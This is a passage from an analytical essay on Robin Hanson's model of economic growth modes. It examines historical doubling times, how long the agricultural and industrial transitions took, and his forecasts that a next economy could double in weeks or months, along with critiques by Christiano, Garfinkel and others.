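| 1765 | 200 | 3 | 170 |
| 1860 | 100 | 2 | 85 |
| 1900 | 40 | 2.5 | 53 |
| 1940 | 40 | 1 | 32 |
| 1960 | 20 | 2 | 23 |
| 1975 | 15 | 1.3 | 19 |
| 1995 | 20 | 0.75 | 17 |

No doubling was more than three times as fast as the one before it. The doubling time of world product fell from 1,000 years to 15, a factor of 67, over seven steps.

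The size of the industrial jump therefore depends on where the industrial era begins. From 1570 to 1995, world product on Christiano's list doubled about every 61 years, which is 15 times as fast as a farming economy that doubles every 900 years. If the era begins in 1860, the average doubling time is 27 years and the factor is 33. If it begins in 1940, the average is 18 years and the factor is 49. Hanson's approach is reasonable because it measures the new mode only after growth has settled down. But someone using data only up to 1900 would have found a much smaller jump, even though the economy was already industrial by most people's standards.

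The list does not refute Hanson's model, though. The last column is nearly as gradual as Christiano's own figures, even though its curve is made up only of exponentials with constant growth rates. The list does rule out a clean break. Adding a 15-year mode directly to a 900-year mode might give successive doublings of about 835, 65, 24 and 18 years, with one thirteen-fold step that the record does not contain. Hanson needed the 58-year term to avoid this step, so his good fit after 1700 comes partly from a term that he does not regard as a real mode.

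The beginning of farming looks more abrupt. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched a world product series, drawn mostly from De Long, for doublings more than four times as fast as any earlier one. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years but had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. It also found a probable case between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and none around the industrial revolution. The population figures are worst for the period containing both cases, so they are weak evidence of exactly how abrupt the change was.

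Dividing a smooth growth trend into eras could produce similar jumps in growth rate. AI Impacts reads De Long's data as one accelerating trend, in which each doubling of the world economy multiplied its percentage growth rate by about 1.4 to 1.7. If so, growth would speed up by a factor of between 13 and 49 over the farming era's roughly seven and a half doublings, and by the same factor over any other period with that many doublings. Two of Hanson's regularities, the similar jumps and the similar number of doublings per era, would then follow from the smooth trend and would not show that separate modes existed.

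This makes the farming era the best place to compare the two views. If growth depends on the size of the economy, it should have sped up steadily between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, whereas Hanson's model has it nearly constant. In De Long's preferred series, growth was 1.6 times as fast between 1000 and 1500 AD as between 5000 and 1000 BC. World product grew about 25-fold between the midpoints of those two periods, which should have made growth about six times as fast by Roodman's estimate of how growth rises with size. The data therefore fit Hanson's model better in this era.

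Garfinkel ran a similar test on population figures up to 1700. He assumed that the growth rate is proportional to population raised to a power b, and estimated b. A value of 0 means exponential growth, with a constant rate as in Hanson's model, and a value of 1 means a growth rate proportional to population, as in Kremer's. Garfinkel's confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0 but not 1. Roodman's estimate of 0.55, based on world product, is just above that range. Garfinkel gives his result little weight because the population figures are too unreliable.

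Christiano replied that if population grew fivefold between AD 0 and 1700, and had grown at that rate since 10,000 BC, it would have increased about 13,000-fold before AD 0. That is far too much, so growth must have been slower earlier. This is evidence against a constant rate since 10,000 BC, but it is only weak evidence against Hanson's curve, on which farming becomes the largest term only around 4700 BC. Christiano also accepted that a 50% error in the AD 1 population estimate would remove most of the apparent acceleration. He was provisionally willing to drop that evidence, which he counted as the loss of one data point for the smooth view.

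The numbers are inconclusive, so Garfinkel's case for distinct phases relies more on what economic historians say about how growth worked. He argues that growth in the farming era probably came mostly from clearing land, spreading better crops and accumulating things like draught animals, which nomadic people could not do. Farmers got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, and that limited how much each person could produce. Fossil fuels removed that limit, and organised research made invention a much larger source of growth.

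Garfinkel also points out that the industrial revolution was very local. China had perhaps 30 times as many people as Britain and comparable technology, yet most of the key inventions came from Britain. We would expect the reverse if growth mainly depended on the number of people who might have ideas. In a more recent example, South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of their separate existence. Bad institutions, unlike size, can explain that gap, and Garfinkel thinks similar obstacles may once have held back every country.

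Steady growth in the richest countries is further evidence for a distinct industrial era. Output per person in the United States has grown at much the same rate for two centuries, while a smoothly accelerating economy should have sped up many times over. Defenders of the smooth view can answer that growth depended on population, and that the feedback weakened once richer families stopped having more children. *1960*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, plots doubling times as a nearly straight line heading for zero early in this century, and its full title dates the end of that trend to 1960. The population explanation is plausible, but it adds a break in the dynamics to a theory that was attractive mainly because it needed none.

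Christiano replies to Garfinkel that three exponentials have more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. In his own experiments, two unrelated curves spliced together could match data from a process that was continuous and random. He also argues that if the many differences between farming and industrial societies arose separately, each would speed up growth a little, and the total would look smooth. Garfinkel answers that they arose within the same few centuries and that some caused others. He cites Robert Allen's account, in which trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth building, and cheap coal made them worth running.

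The two sides are closer on farming than on industry. Christiano accepts that there is a good reason to expect a break when the food people grow overtakes the food they find, and he has more sympathy for that distinction than for the industrial one. Garfinkel says only that distinct phases are at least about as plausible as noisy acceleration. Roodman mostly sided with Christiano, but his favourite part of the essay was the radiocarbon studies, because they suggest that farming sped up population growth separately in several regions. Garfinkel is less sure of them and thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that they are almost useless for this question.

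The case for a distinct event is thus stronger for the farming jump, but its size depends on prehistoric populations that nobody can measure well. The data for the industrial jump are much better, and they show growth speeding up gradually, with no obvious date to divide one era from the next.

Even if growth did come in distinct phases, Hanson's exact ratios would also require a roughly constant growth rate within each era. Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative to smooth acceleration is that growth before industry was irregular and stayed below a rough ceiling, which was higher for farmers than for foragers. In that case, the doubling times of 900 years and 230,000 years are averages over good and bad times, and the speed-up factor between them reflects both the change in the ceiling and how often each kind of society came near it.

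## How long did the past transitions take?

In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson puts the agricultural transition at a few millennia and the industrial one at a few centuries. Both are shorter than the previous doubling time, but by very different margins. If the transitions took roughly 3,000 and 300 years, the first lasted a little over 1% of a forager doubling time and the second about a third of a farming one. His upper limit on transition length varies between sources. In *The Age of Em*, a talk about his book, he says only that the transitions took less than the previous doubling time. In *Flexible Law Wins*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that doubling times fell by a factor of more than 150 "within a quarter of a previous doubling time".

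All of these lengths depend on where one puts the start and the end. Growth leaves the old rate so gradually that nobody could tell the first few decades from ordinary good luck, and it may approach the new rate just as gradually. One person could date the start of the industrial transition to 1500 and another to 1750, and they could also disagree about whether it has finished. Hanson, in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, says it "is not over yet", because he expects the doubling time to keep falling towards six years. *A note on historical economic growth* allows that growth may have accelerated continuously, in which case the transition has no natural start or end.

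### From 10% to 90% of the way

In Hanson's CES combination, the curve with an adjustable power a for the sharpness of each change, world growth is a weighted average of the old mode's rate g₁ and the new mode's rate g₂. The weight w on the new rate climbs from zero to one, so the transition length can be defined as the time w takes to go from 0.1 to 0.9. During that time, growth covers the middle 80% of the distance between the two rates. People who study the spread of technologies often use the same interval.

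The weight depends on the ratio of the new mode's term, y, to the old mode's term, x:

w / (1 − w) = (y / x)^a

The ratio y / x grows at the rate g₂ − g₁, so the logarithm of the left-hand side rises in a straight line with slope a × (g₂ − g₁). That makes w a logistic curve, the S-shape that starts slowly, steepens and levels off. The left-hand side equals 1/9 when w is 0.1 and 9 when w is 0.9. It must therefore grow 81-fold, and the natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, which gives

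transition length = 4.39 / (a × (g₂ − g₁))

For farming, the growth rate rose from 0.0003% to 0.076% a year and the power is 2.4, so the transition took 4.39 / (2.4 × 0.00076), or about 2,400 years. For industry, the growth rate rose from 0.076% to 11% a year and the power is 0.094, so the transition took 4.39 / (0.094 × 0.109), or about 430 years.

Hanson published the doubling times and powers but not these lengths. These and the other lengths calculated below are new calculations from his parameters. The table also applies the 10% and 90% marks to his other curve, the sum of four exponentials. In the table, that curve's unexplained 58-year term counts as part of the transition from farming to industry.

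| Transition and curve | 10% of the way | 90% of the way | Years | Doublings of the old mode | Doublings of the new mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, CES | 6060 BC | 3650 BC | 2,400 | 0.01 | 2.7 |
| Farming, sum | 7440 BC | 1960 BC | 5,500 | 0.02 | 6.4 |
| Industry, CES | 1806 | 2234 | 430 | 0.47 | 68 |
| Industry, sum | 1696 | 1961 | 265 | 0.31 | 18 |

Both curves agree with "a few millennia" and "a few centuries", and every length is below one old doubling, but the lengths vary too widely below that limit to suggest a typical one. On the CES curve, the industrial transition takes more than forty times as many old doublings as the agricultural one. Most of that gap comes from the powers, which differ by a factor of about 25, and the rest comes from industry's somewhat smaller speed-up. Measured in new doublings, the gap is still about 25-fold. The two transitions are most alike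 when measured in years, where they differ less than sixfold.

The choice of 10% and 90% is a convention, and the next table shows what other choices do to the CES lengths.

| Part of the distance between the two rates | Farming, years | Farming, old doublings | Industry, years | Industry, old doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 75% | 1,200 | 0.005 | 210 | 0.24 |
| 10% to 90% | 2,400 | 0.01 | 430 | 0.47 |
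| 5% to 95% | 3,200 | 0.014 | 570 | 0.63 |
| 1% to 99% | 5,000 | 0.023 | 890 | 0.98 |

Under the widest definition, the industrial transition runs from the 1570s to the 2460s, just within the limit of one farming doubling time. No reasonable choice of start and end points brings the farming transition close to its own limit.

Measuring a transition by the percentage of the distance covered between two growth rates also misses much of the early change. When growth is a tenth of the way from the farming rate to 11% a year, it is already 15 times the farming rate. One could instead measure from when growth reaches twice the old rate to when it reaches half the new one. This gives much the same comparison. The industrial transition then runs from about 1540 to 2020, or 0.53 of a farming doubling time, and the agricultural transition takes about 3,000 years, or 0.013 of a forager doubling time.

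The statement in *Flexible Law Wins* fits farming but not industry. A quarter of a farming doubling time is about 227 years. In any period of that length, the doubling time falls by at most about sevenfold on the CES curve and about sixfold on the sum of exponentials. Hanson's curves support either the factor of 150 or the short transition, but not both together. The factor of 150 compares farming with a final speed that the CES curve does not approach until after 2200, while the short transition describes growth up to the twentieth century, when growth was closer to 60 times as fast as under farming.

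Christiano's test counts growth as abrupt if one doubling is more than four times as fast as any earlier one, and it needs no start or end date. AI Impacts applied the test and found such doublings around the beginning of farming but none around the industrial revolution. The CES curve suggests a reason. On that curve, world product doubles only 1.3 times between the 10% and 90% marks of the agricultural transition, so one doubling can be much faster than the one before it. It doubles 34 times between the same marks of the industrial transition, and each doubling is only a little faster than the last. The human economy has doubled fewer than 30 times in two million years, so the industrial curve extends far beyond the evidence.

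### Why one old doubling is an easy limit to meet

If the new mode grows a hundred or more times as fast as the old, the transition will almost certainly take less than one doubling time of the old economy.

Suppose the speed-up factor is 150. When growth is a tenth of the way to the new rate, it is already 16 times as fast as before. If it then took a whole old doubling time to reach the 90% mark, world product would double at least 16 times on the way. But world product doubled only about nine times in the entire foraging era, and seven or eight times in the entire farming era. A transition that broke Hanson's limit would therefore have to contain more growth than a whole era. So if one accepts that the speed-ups were very large and that modes last for something like seven to ten doublings, one needs hardly any further evidence to conclude that the transitions were short.

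The formula leads to the same conclusion. Write k for the speed-up factor and divide the transition length by the old doubling time:

length in old doublings = 6.34 / (a × (k − 1))

In a plain sum, where a = 1, the two modes grow without affecting each other. The transition then lasts 0.04 old doublings for a speed-up factor of 150, 0.11 for a factor of 60, and 0.7 for a factor of 10. It stays within the limit as long as one mode grows more than about seven times as fast as the other.

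Growth can also speed up this quickly without separate modes. Roodman estimated that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy raised to the power 0.55. Without his random shocks, such an economy starting at the farming rate would go from 10% to 90% of the way to a rate 144 times as high in about 0.15 of a farming doubling, or under 140 years. That is further below Hanson's limit than the transition to industry on his own CES curve, so short transitions are no evidence for growth modes over continuous acceleration.

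The limit does rule out transitions with a very low CES power. With the industrial speed-up of 144, a transition would take longer than one farming doubling if the power were below 0.044, and the fitted value of 0.094 is only about twice that. The farming transition would have broken the limit only with a power below 0.026, about a ninetieth of the fitted 2.4. Hanson's claim is therefore slightly informative about the industrial transition and almost uninformative about the farming one.

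### Replacement and mutual help

Hanson attributes the difference between the two powers to how the modes affected each other. Farming competed with foraging for land and labour, while farming and industry made each other more productive. He separates the two cases by whether the modes together produce less or more than the sum of what each would produce alone. At a power of 2.4, two modes of equal size together produce only a third more than either would alone, instead of twice as much. At a power between 0 and 1, such as industry's 0.094, they produce more than the sum, and Hanson calls them complements. Economists usually draw the line at a power of zero, where the elasticity of substitution is 1, and normally speak of complements only when the elasticity is below that. A power of 0.094 corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.1, so by their definition farming and industry would be weak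 substitutes.

Archaeology gives the farming half of this explanation some support. *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use* (ArchaeoGLOBE Project, 2019) draws on 711 questionnaires from 255 archaeologists about land use in 146 regions, at ten dates from 10,000 years ago to 1850. Over the long run, herding and farming replaced foraging, and the change seems to have been largely irreversible. But in some places farming merged with foraging or coexisted with it for a time, either because different peoples lived near each other or because the same people changed their work with the seasons. In those places, the relationship between farming and foraging looks more like a plain sum, or even a partnership, than like competition.

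The fitted power is weak evidence of competition in any case. Only two of Hanson's data points, for 5000 and 4000 BC, fall between 10% and 90% of the way through the agricultural transition on his CES curve, and the size of the population around 5000 BC is disputed. His sum of exponentials, in which foraging and farming do not affect each other, fits the whole series almost as well. The low power for industry is based on much better data, but the slow spread of factories from country to country could produce it even if farming and industry did not especially complement each other.

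### The dates that archaeologists and historians give

Archaeologists' dates for the start of farming are earlier than Hanson's, and their dates for its spread are later. *Harvesting cereals at Tappeh Sang-e Chakhmaq and the introduction of farming* dates the change from mobile foraging to settled farming and herding in Southwest Asia to between about 13,000 and 7000 BC. The change took about 6,000 years in that region alone, and it ended about a millennium before world growth was a tenth of the way to the farming rate on the CES curve. Even the local start is uncertain. *Let's go fishing* dates the earliest cereals with visible signs of domestication to 12,000–11,000 years ago, but reports that people cultivated wild plants before then. It also counts at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals independently, so there were many local transitions with different dates.

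The worldwide change took much longer. The ArchaeoGLOBE Project counts foraging as widespread in a region if people practised it on more than a fifth of the land. Foraging had fallen below that level in 40% of regions by about 6000 BC, in 63% by about 1000 BC and in 73% by 1850. The halfway point falls between 6000 and 1000 BC, which is compatible with Hanson's midpoint of 4856 BC, but the transition ended far later than his 90% mark of 3650 BC. Continuous cultivation, rather than shifting plots, was common in only 12 regions around 4000 BC and in 65 about two thousand years ago.

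Counts of regions overstate how long the economy took to change. Farmers live much closer together than foragers, so most of a region's people could be farmers while foragers still used a good part of its land. An empty region also counts as much as a crowded one. Hanson's curve follows total output, which should have shifted earlier than land use.

The local evidence raises a different difficulty, because growth did not climb steadily from one rate to another. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes a theory in which a settled life and a diet rich in cereals first led early farmers to have many more children, so their numbers grew by 1% to 2% a year. Disease and poorer nutrition then raised the death rate until growth stopped. Radiocarbon studies have found this pattern in several parts of Europe. A population that grows by 1% a year doubles in about 70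 years, 13 times as fast as the farming era's average. On this account, each region grew quickly and then stopped, and world growth rose smoothly only because these bursts came at different times. The length of the agricultural transition would then mainly reflect how fast farming spread.

None of the longer datings exceeds Hanson's limit for farming. The period from 13,000 BC to 1850 is nearly 15,000 years, but that is only 0.07 of a forager doubling, or about 0.7 if foraging growth began just 200,000 years ago and the doubling time was 22,000 years. The long dating is a bigger problem for the idea of a farming mode. Fifteen thousand years is 16 farming doublings, about twice as many as Hanson gives the whole era, so the world would have been in transition throughout. The farming doubling time of 900 years, on which both speed-up factors depend, would then be an average taken during the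 transition.

Historians' dates for industry are closer to the fitted ones. The economist Oded Galor divides history into a Malthusian regime, an intermediate one and a regime of sustained growth. *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015), a critique of his theory, reports that he dates the end of the Malthusian regime to around 1750 in developed regions and 1900 in less-developed ones, and the start of sustained growth to around 1850 in developed regions. The developed regions therefore took about a century, or 0.11 of a farming doubling. If the others also took a century, the world's transition lasted from 1750 to 2000, or 0.28 of a doubling. De Long's series gives a similar answer. In the eighteenth century, growth passed 10% of the way from the farming rate to a 15-year doubling time, and it passed 90% soon after 1950.

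*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* rejects the idea of a takeoff unless the data show a prominent change from stagnation to growth at the time Galor's theory predicts. A change from one kind of growth to another does not count. This objection has less force against Hanson, who thinks farming economies were growing slowly all along.

The industrial transition would have to last more than about 900 years to exceed one farming doubling. If it ended when growth peaked in the 1960s, it would have to have begun before about 1050, far earlier than Galor's dates. If it began in 1500 and is still under way, it would have to continue past 2400. The limit of one doubling is less secure if farming economies doubled faster than Hanson thinks. With a farming doubling time of 500 years, the CES curve's 430 years would be 0.86 of a doubling, and the wider 5% to 95% interval would be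 longer than one doubling.

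## How does the pattern lead to an economy that doubles in weeks or months?

Hanson estimates how fast the next economy would grow by dividing the present economy's doubling time by a past speed-up factor. He treats each past speed-up as a sample of what the next one might be, so he gets one estimate from each. In the May 2000 version of his paper, he did this for both of his fitted curves.

### Dividing by the past speed-ups

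In Hanson's CES combination, the industrial economy's final doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing this by 246, the factor by which growth sped up with farming, gives a doubling time of 1.3 weeks for the next economy. Hanson's other results are below.

| Past jump | CES factor | Next doubling time, from 6.3 years | Factor in the sum of exponentials | Next doubling time, from 15 years |
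|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains to foraging | 152 | 2.1 weeks | 148 | 0.1 years |
| Foraging to farming | 246 | 1.3 weeks | 267 | 0.05 years |
| Farming to industry | 144 | 2.3 weeks | – | – |
| Farming to the 58-year term | – | – | 15 | 1 year |
| 58-year term to industry | – | – | 4 | 4 years |

The same 54 data points therefore support a forecast of either two weeks or four years, depending on the curve. Hanson preferred the CES curve and called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but that precision depends on the extrapolated 6.3 years.

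The longest forecasts from the sum of exponentials also deserve little weight, because they assume the next jump will resemble only one of the two steps into which the 58-year term splits the industrial revolution. Merging the steps gives a factor of 57 and a next doubling time of about three months. The sum of exponentials then gives a range from just under three weeks to three months.

The rest of the disagreement comes from the present doubling time, which enters the calculation twice if one uses the industrial speed-up. A shorter doubling time for industry lowers the number to be divided and also raises the factor to divide it by:

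next doubling time = (industrial doubling time)² / (farming doubling time)

Replacing a doubling time of 15 years with 6.3 therefore shortens the forecast almost sixfold, from three months to 2.3 weeks. Using 20 years, which is close to the actual pace since 2000, lengthens it to more than five months. Dividing those 20 years by the farming speed-up of 250 gives about four weeks. A range of one to five months has better support than two weeks, because growth since 2000 has been slower than the 6.3-year rate. But that range assumes the farming speed-up of 250 is correct. If foraging growth began only 200,000 years ago and the speed-up was about 25, the next doubling time would be nearly ten months.

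### The forecasts from 1998 to 2016

The range Hanson announced in June 1998, one month to four years, is close to what the sum of exponentials gives. By March 2000, he had posted a revised abstract in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson, 2000) with a doubling time "measured in weeks, not years". The abstract also describes the past transitions in the terms he uses for the CES curve, so the forecast doubling time seems to have fallen mainly because he changed the formula.

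The December 2000 abstract has "days" where the earlier one had "weeks", but this is mostly a change of wording. The CES results of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks are 9 to 16 days, and the text of the later version still gives "roughly two weeks or less", as quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*.

The Hanson essay that Finney reposted in 2004 forecasts a doubling time of seven to sixteen days. The sixteen days are 6.3 years divided by 144. A doubling time of seven days requires a speed-up of about 300, and the only one that large in the essay comes from comparing the growth of animal brains with the growing distance between galaxies. Without that comparison, the largest factor is 250 and the shortest forecast is about nine days.

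Hanson (2006) predicted a doubling every week or two in *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later brought the forecast to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014), which gives a doubling time of about two weeks if another transition matches the previous two. His arithmetic is right, since he uses Hanson's CES figures, and the two human transitions in them give 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He also says that the world economy has not yet reached the 6.3-year doubling time. He puts little weight on the historical pattern and bases his case for taking machine intelligence seriously on other arguments.

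| Date | Source | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | Hanson, mailing list | one month to four years |
| March 2000 | Hanson, abstract | weeks |
| May 2000 | Hanson, CES curve | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| December 2000 | Hanson, abstract | days |
| 2004 (reposted) | Hanson, essay | 7 to 16 days |
| 2006 | Hanson, essay | one or two weeks |
| 2008 | IEEE Spectrum | a week to a month |
| 2014 | Bostrom | about two weeks |
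| 2016 | Hanson's book on brain emulations | a few weeks or months |

In the 2016 book, Hanson bases the doubling time of a few weeks or months on the historical pattern. He separately guesses that an economy of emulated minds would double about once a month, and he gives the same figure in an undated post on Overcoming Bias.

The doubling time of "a week to a month" forecast in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 is about a third of what the numbers printed beside it imply. Dividing the 15-year doubling time by the factors of 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months. Those factors would give the forecast range only if the present economy doubled about every five years. Hanson's 6.3-year doubling time comes fairly close, giving nine days to five and a half weeks, but it goes with an industrial factor of 144, not 60. He may have rounded the CES results outwards.

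The same problem is worse in the 2006 essay. Hanson gives doubling times of a thousand years for farming and fifteen for industry, a ratio of 67, but writes that each mode grew over a hundred times faster than the one before. To go from fifteen years to a week or two, the economy would have to speed up by a factor of about 400 to 800, more than in any past transition in the essay. In both articles, Hanson describes the present economy by its observed doubling time but seems to forecast the next one from the doubling time he extrapolated.

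### How the change would unfold

The speed of the change depends on the new growth rate and on the CES power. The next table uses the same 10% and 90% marks as for past transitions and starts from an economy that doubles every 15 years.

| New doubling time | As gradual as industry (power 0.094) | As sharp as farming (power 2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 weeks | 1.7 years | 3 weeks |
| 2.3 weeks | 3 years | 6 weeks |
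| 1 month | 5.6 years | 2.7 months |
| 3 months | 17 years | 8 months |

A doubling time of 2.3 weeks is a continuous growth rate of about 15.7 per year, compared with 0.046 now. The industry-like transition therefore takes 4.39 / (0.094 × 15.7) years, or about three years, and the farming-like one takes 4.39 / (2.4 × 15.7) years, or about six weeks.

Hanson's statements about the transition's length mostly fall within this range. *Testing My Growth Model* allows five years for a change to monthly doubling or faster, which is near the 5.6 years in the table. The 2006 essay says only that the transition would take less than fifteen years, the economy's current doubling time. A gradual transition to a three-month doubling time would take longer than that, so the slowest forecast from the 2008 inputs fits Hanson's pattern only if the change is sharper than the industrial transition.

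At the 10% mark, the economy would already be doubling about every five months, on the way to doubling every 2.3 weeks, so people would notice the change well before then. Hanson's May 2000 paper gives an example with the same low power as the industrial transition and a start date of 2041, chosen for illustration. In that year the new mode raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value, which is hard to tell from an ordinary good year. By 2047, if nothing limits growth, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040, which on the CES curve means about 29 doublings in roughly six years.

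Hanson gave yearly growth rates for much the same scenario in the essay reposted in 2004. The table compares his rates with those calculated from the CES formula, assuming a final doubling time of 2.3 weeks and an extra half percentage point of growth in 2041.

| Year | Hanson's growth rate | Rate from the formula | Doubling time at Hanson's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 6% | 6% | 12 years |
| 2041 | about 6.5% | 6.5% | 11 years |
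| 2042 | 8% | 8% | 9 years |
| 2043 | 14% | 15% | 5 years |
| 2044 | 50% | 46% | 17 months |
| 2045 | 150% | 170% | 5.5 months |
| 2046 | 500% | 530% | 7 weeks |

The two columns agree well only if Hanson's percentages are continuous rates. The distinction makes a large difference in the last rows. Ordinary growth of 500% a year would make the economy six times as large after one year, while a continuous rate of 500% would make it about 150 times as large.

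The starting rate of 6% also comes from the CES curve and is higher than actual world growth. A lower starting rate would hardly change the later years of the scenario, because by 2044 nearly all the growth comes from the new mode. It would change the size of the early signs but not how fast they grow, since the extra growth more than quadruples each year whatever the starting rate.

In the faster 2008 version, published in IEEE Spectrum, the economy begins to double annually within three years of a noticeable departure from normal growth, then perhaps grows a million-fold within two more years. With a final doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the formula supports the first part, since growth goes from 8% a year to an annual doubling in a little over two years. But in the two years after that, the economy grows only about 400-fold, not a million-fold. Growing a million-fold in that time would require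 a final doubling time of about ten days. If the new economy eventually doubled every month, the slow end of the article's range, it would grow only about 17-fold in those two years.

This kind of transition also conflicts with Hanson's claim that modes last for similar numbers of doublings. With a power of 0.094, the economy doubles about 34 times between the 10% and 90% marks, whatever the old and new growth rates are. But foraging, farming and industry so far have each lasted only seven to ten doublings. In the scenario that begins in 2041, the economy has doubled ten times by about the middle of 2046, when growth is still less than half its final rate. If the new mode lasted no more doublings than the old ones, another mode would take over before this one reached full speed.

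A farming-like transition avoids the conflict, because the economy doubles only 1.3 times between the two marks. In Hanson's gradual scenario, growth changes less suddenly, but the economy must grow far more in total before the new mode is fully in place.

### Monthly doubling and the end of the new mode

Small differences between the forecast doubling times turn into enormous differences after a year.

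| Doubling time | Size of the economy after one year, if it starts at 1 |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.035 |
| 4 years | 1.19 |
| 1 year | 2 |
| 3 months | 16 |
| 1 month | 4,096 |
| 2.3 weeks | about 7 million |
| 1.3 weeks | about 1 trillion |

An economy that doubles every month grows by about 410,000% a year. The four-year doubling time in the 1998 forecast is much slower, at 19% a year. That would be unprecedented for the world economy, but it is below the 30% that much of the literature on AI and growth calls explosive. Bostrom calculates that the world would be about 34 times richer by 2100 if it kept growing at the pace of the previous fifty years. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow that much in about ten weeks.

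When the economist Arnold Kling discussed the 2008 article at Econlib (2008), a commenter asked how the world's population could start spending twice as much money within a month. Kling replied that the doubling refers to real output, so people or machines would have to produce twice as much each month as the month before. He agreed that this would take productivity gains that are absurdly fast by present standards, but added that the growth of the last fifty years would have looked just as absurd in 1500. Another commenter objected that nature limits what technology can do, and that a second leap of the same proportion is harder after so much progress.

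Hanson also expects limits, but only after much more growth. If a mode lasts seven to ten doublings, one that doubles every month would last less than a year, and one that doubles every 2.3 weeks would last about four or five months at full speed. In his 2016 book, he writes that the economy may double another ten times within a year or two of reaching its new rate and then be ready to change again, perhaps to a mode that doubles in hours. This is consistent with dividing a month by 60 or 250, which gives 12 hours or 3 hours.

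Hanson does not think such a sequence could continue for long. In the May 2000 paper, he notes that even a new mode with a "slow" doubling time of two years would last only forty years if it went through twenty doublings, which is more doublings than any human mode has gone through so far. It is unclear how many faster modes could follow, but he thinks the economy would very likely reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

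## When would the next transition come, and how would it first show?

To estimate when the next transition will come, Hanson counts doublings instead of years. Foraging lasted for nine doublings and farming for seven, and industry has had ten so far. If growth modes last for similar numbers of doublings, another transition is "already overdue", as he puts it in IEEE Spectrum. His 2000 paper gives ten possible dates for it, from 1963 to 2162, and three of them have passed.

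### The sample dates

Hanson treats the length of each past mode as a sample of how long the industrial mode might last, just as he treats each past speed-up as a sample of the next. He calls the resulting transition dates "sample dates."

| Curve and counting rule | Industry lasts as long as an earlier human mode | Industry lasts as long as brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials, counting growth of world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
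| CES curve, counting growth of world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES curve, counting growth of the industrial term once it is the largest | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

The 1963 date deserves little weight because it rests on the assumption that industry will last only as long as the unnamed 58-year term, which Hanson regards as a way of smoothing the curve. The other two dates that have passed, 1976 and 1996, come from his preferred curve.

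The last two rows of the table use the same curve and differ only in what they count. One rule counts all the growth that industry has added to world product, including growth from the centuries when the farming term was still larger. By 2000 that came to 9.2 doublings, already more than foraging or farming had produced. The other rule starts the count when the industrial term overtakes the farming term, which on this curve happens in 2020. The farming term was the largest for 6,875 years, from 4856 BC to 2020, and doubled about 7.6 times in that period. If the industrial term also doubles 7.6 times, at 6.3 years per doubling, that would take 48 years, which gives Hanson's date of 2067.

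So the choice of rule moves the forecast by 80 or 90 years. When Finney read a draft in March 2000, he at first thought the overtaking date, which was then 2019, was a typing error. Hanson (2000) promised in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* to improve his presentation of the awkward parts.

The later dates also depend on an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, and the world economy has never grown that fast. At 20 years per doubling, 2067 becomes about 2170 and 2075 becomes about 2200. The same problem affects a date in the IEEE Spectrum article, where Hanson says that a comparison with the 16 doublings of brain growth would put the transition at around 2075. Six more doublings after 2008, at the article's 15 years each, would take until 2098. The 2075 date fits his CES curve, on which growth keeps rising, better than it fits the article's 15-year doubling time.

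### How many doublings has industry had?

Hanson's figure of ten doublings by 2008 requires starting the count in about 1500 and including De Long's allowance for new goods. The next table shows how many doublings other choices give by 2026. It combines De Long's figures and Christiano's list of doublings with Roodman's doubling from 2000 to 2019, and assumes growth of 3% a year after 2019.

| Industry counted from | Doublings without the allowance | Doublings with the allowance |
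|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| 1765 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 1900 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Foraging lasted about 8.9 doublings and farming about 7.5. Industry has clearly lasted more doublings than either only if one accepts the allowance for new kinds of goods and starts the count well before 1900. With a start in 1900 and no allowance, industry would match farming's count in the 2060s and foraging's in the 2090s, at 20 years per doubling. So the claim that a transition is overdue depends on when the industrial era began and how much new kinds of goods are worth, the same two judgements that made the industrial speed-up hard to measure.

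It is also not obvious why modes should last for similar numbers of doublings. One possible reason, offered in Hanson's 2000 paper, is that people get more chances to discover a new growth mode as the economy gets larger, so a transition would come roughly when the economy reached a particular size. If the chance of a discovery in any year is proportional to world product, then the chance during each doubling is twice the chance during the one before, and nine-tenths of the probability falls within about six doublings. The size needed for the next mode is still unknown, so the two past lengths remain the only guide.

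### Erdil's probability calculation

Ege Erdil, a forecaster and former researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has turned the argument into a probability calculation. He assumes that a mode has the same chance of ending during each doubling, however long it has lasted, so the number of doublings it lasts follows an exponential distribution. Nobody knows this chance, so Erdil starts with a standard prior, a starting assumption meant to favour no particular value, and updates it on the evidence.

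The evidence is two completed modes, of 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, and one unfinished mode that has survived for ten. Together they amount to 26.4 doublings during which a transition happened twice. The probability that the industrial mode ends within m more doublings is

1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + m))²

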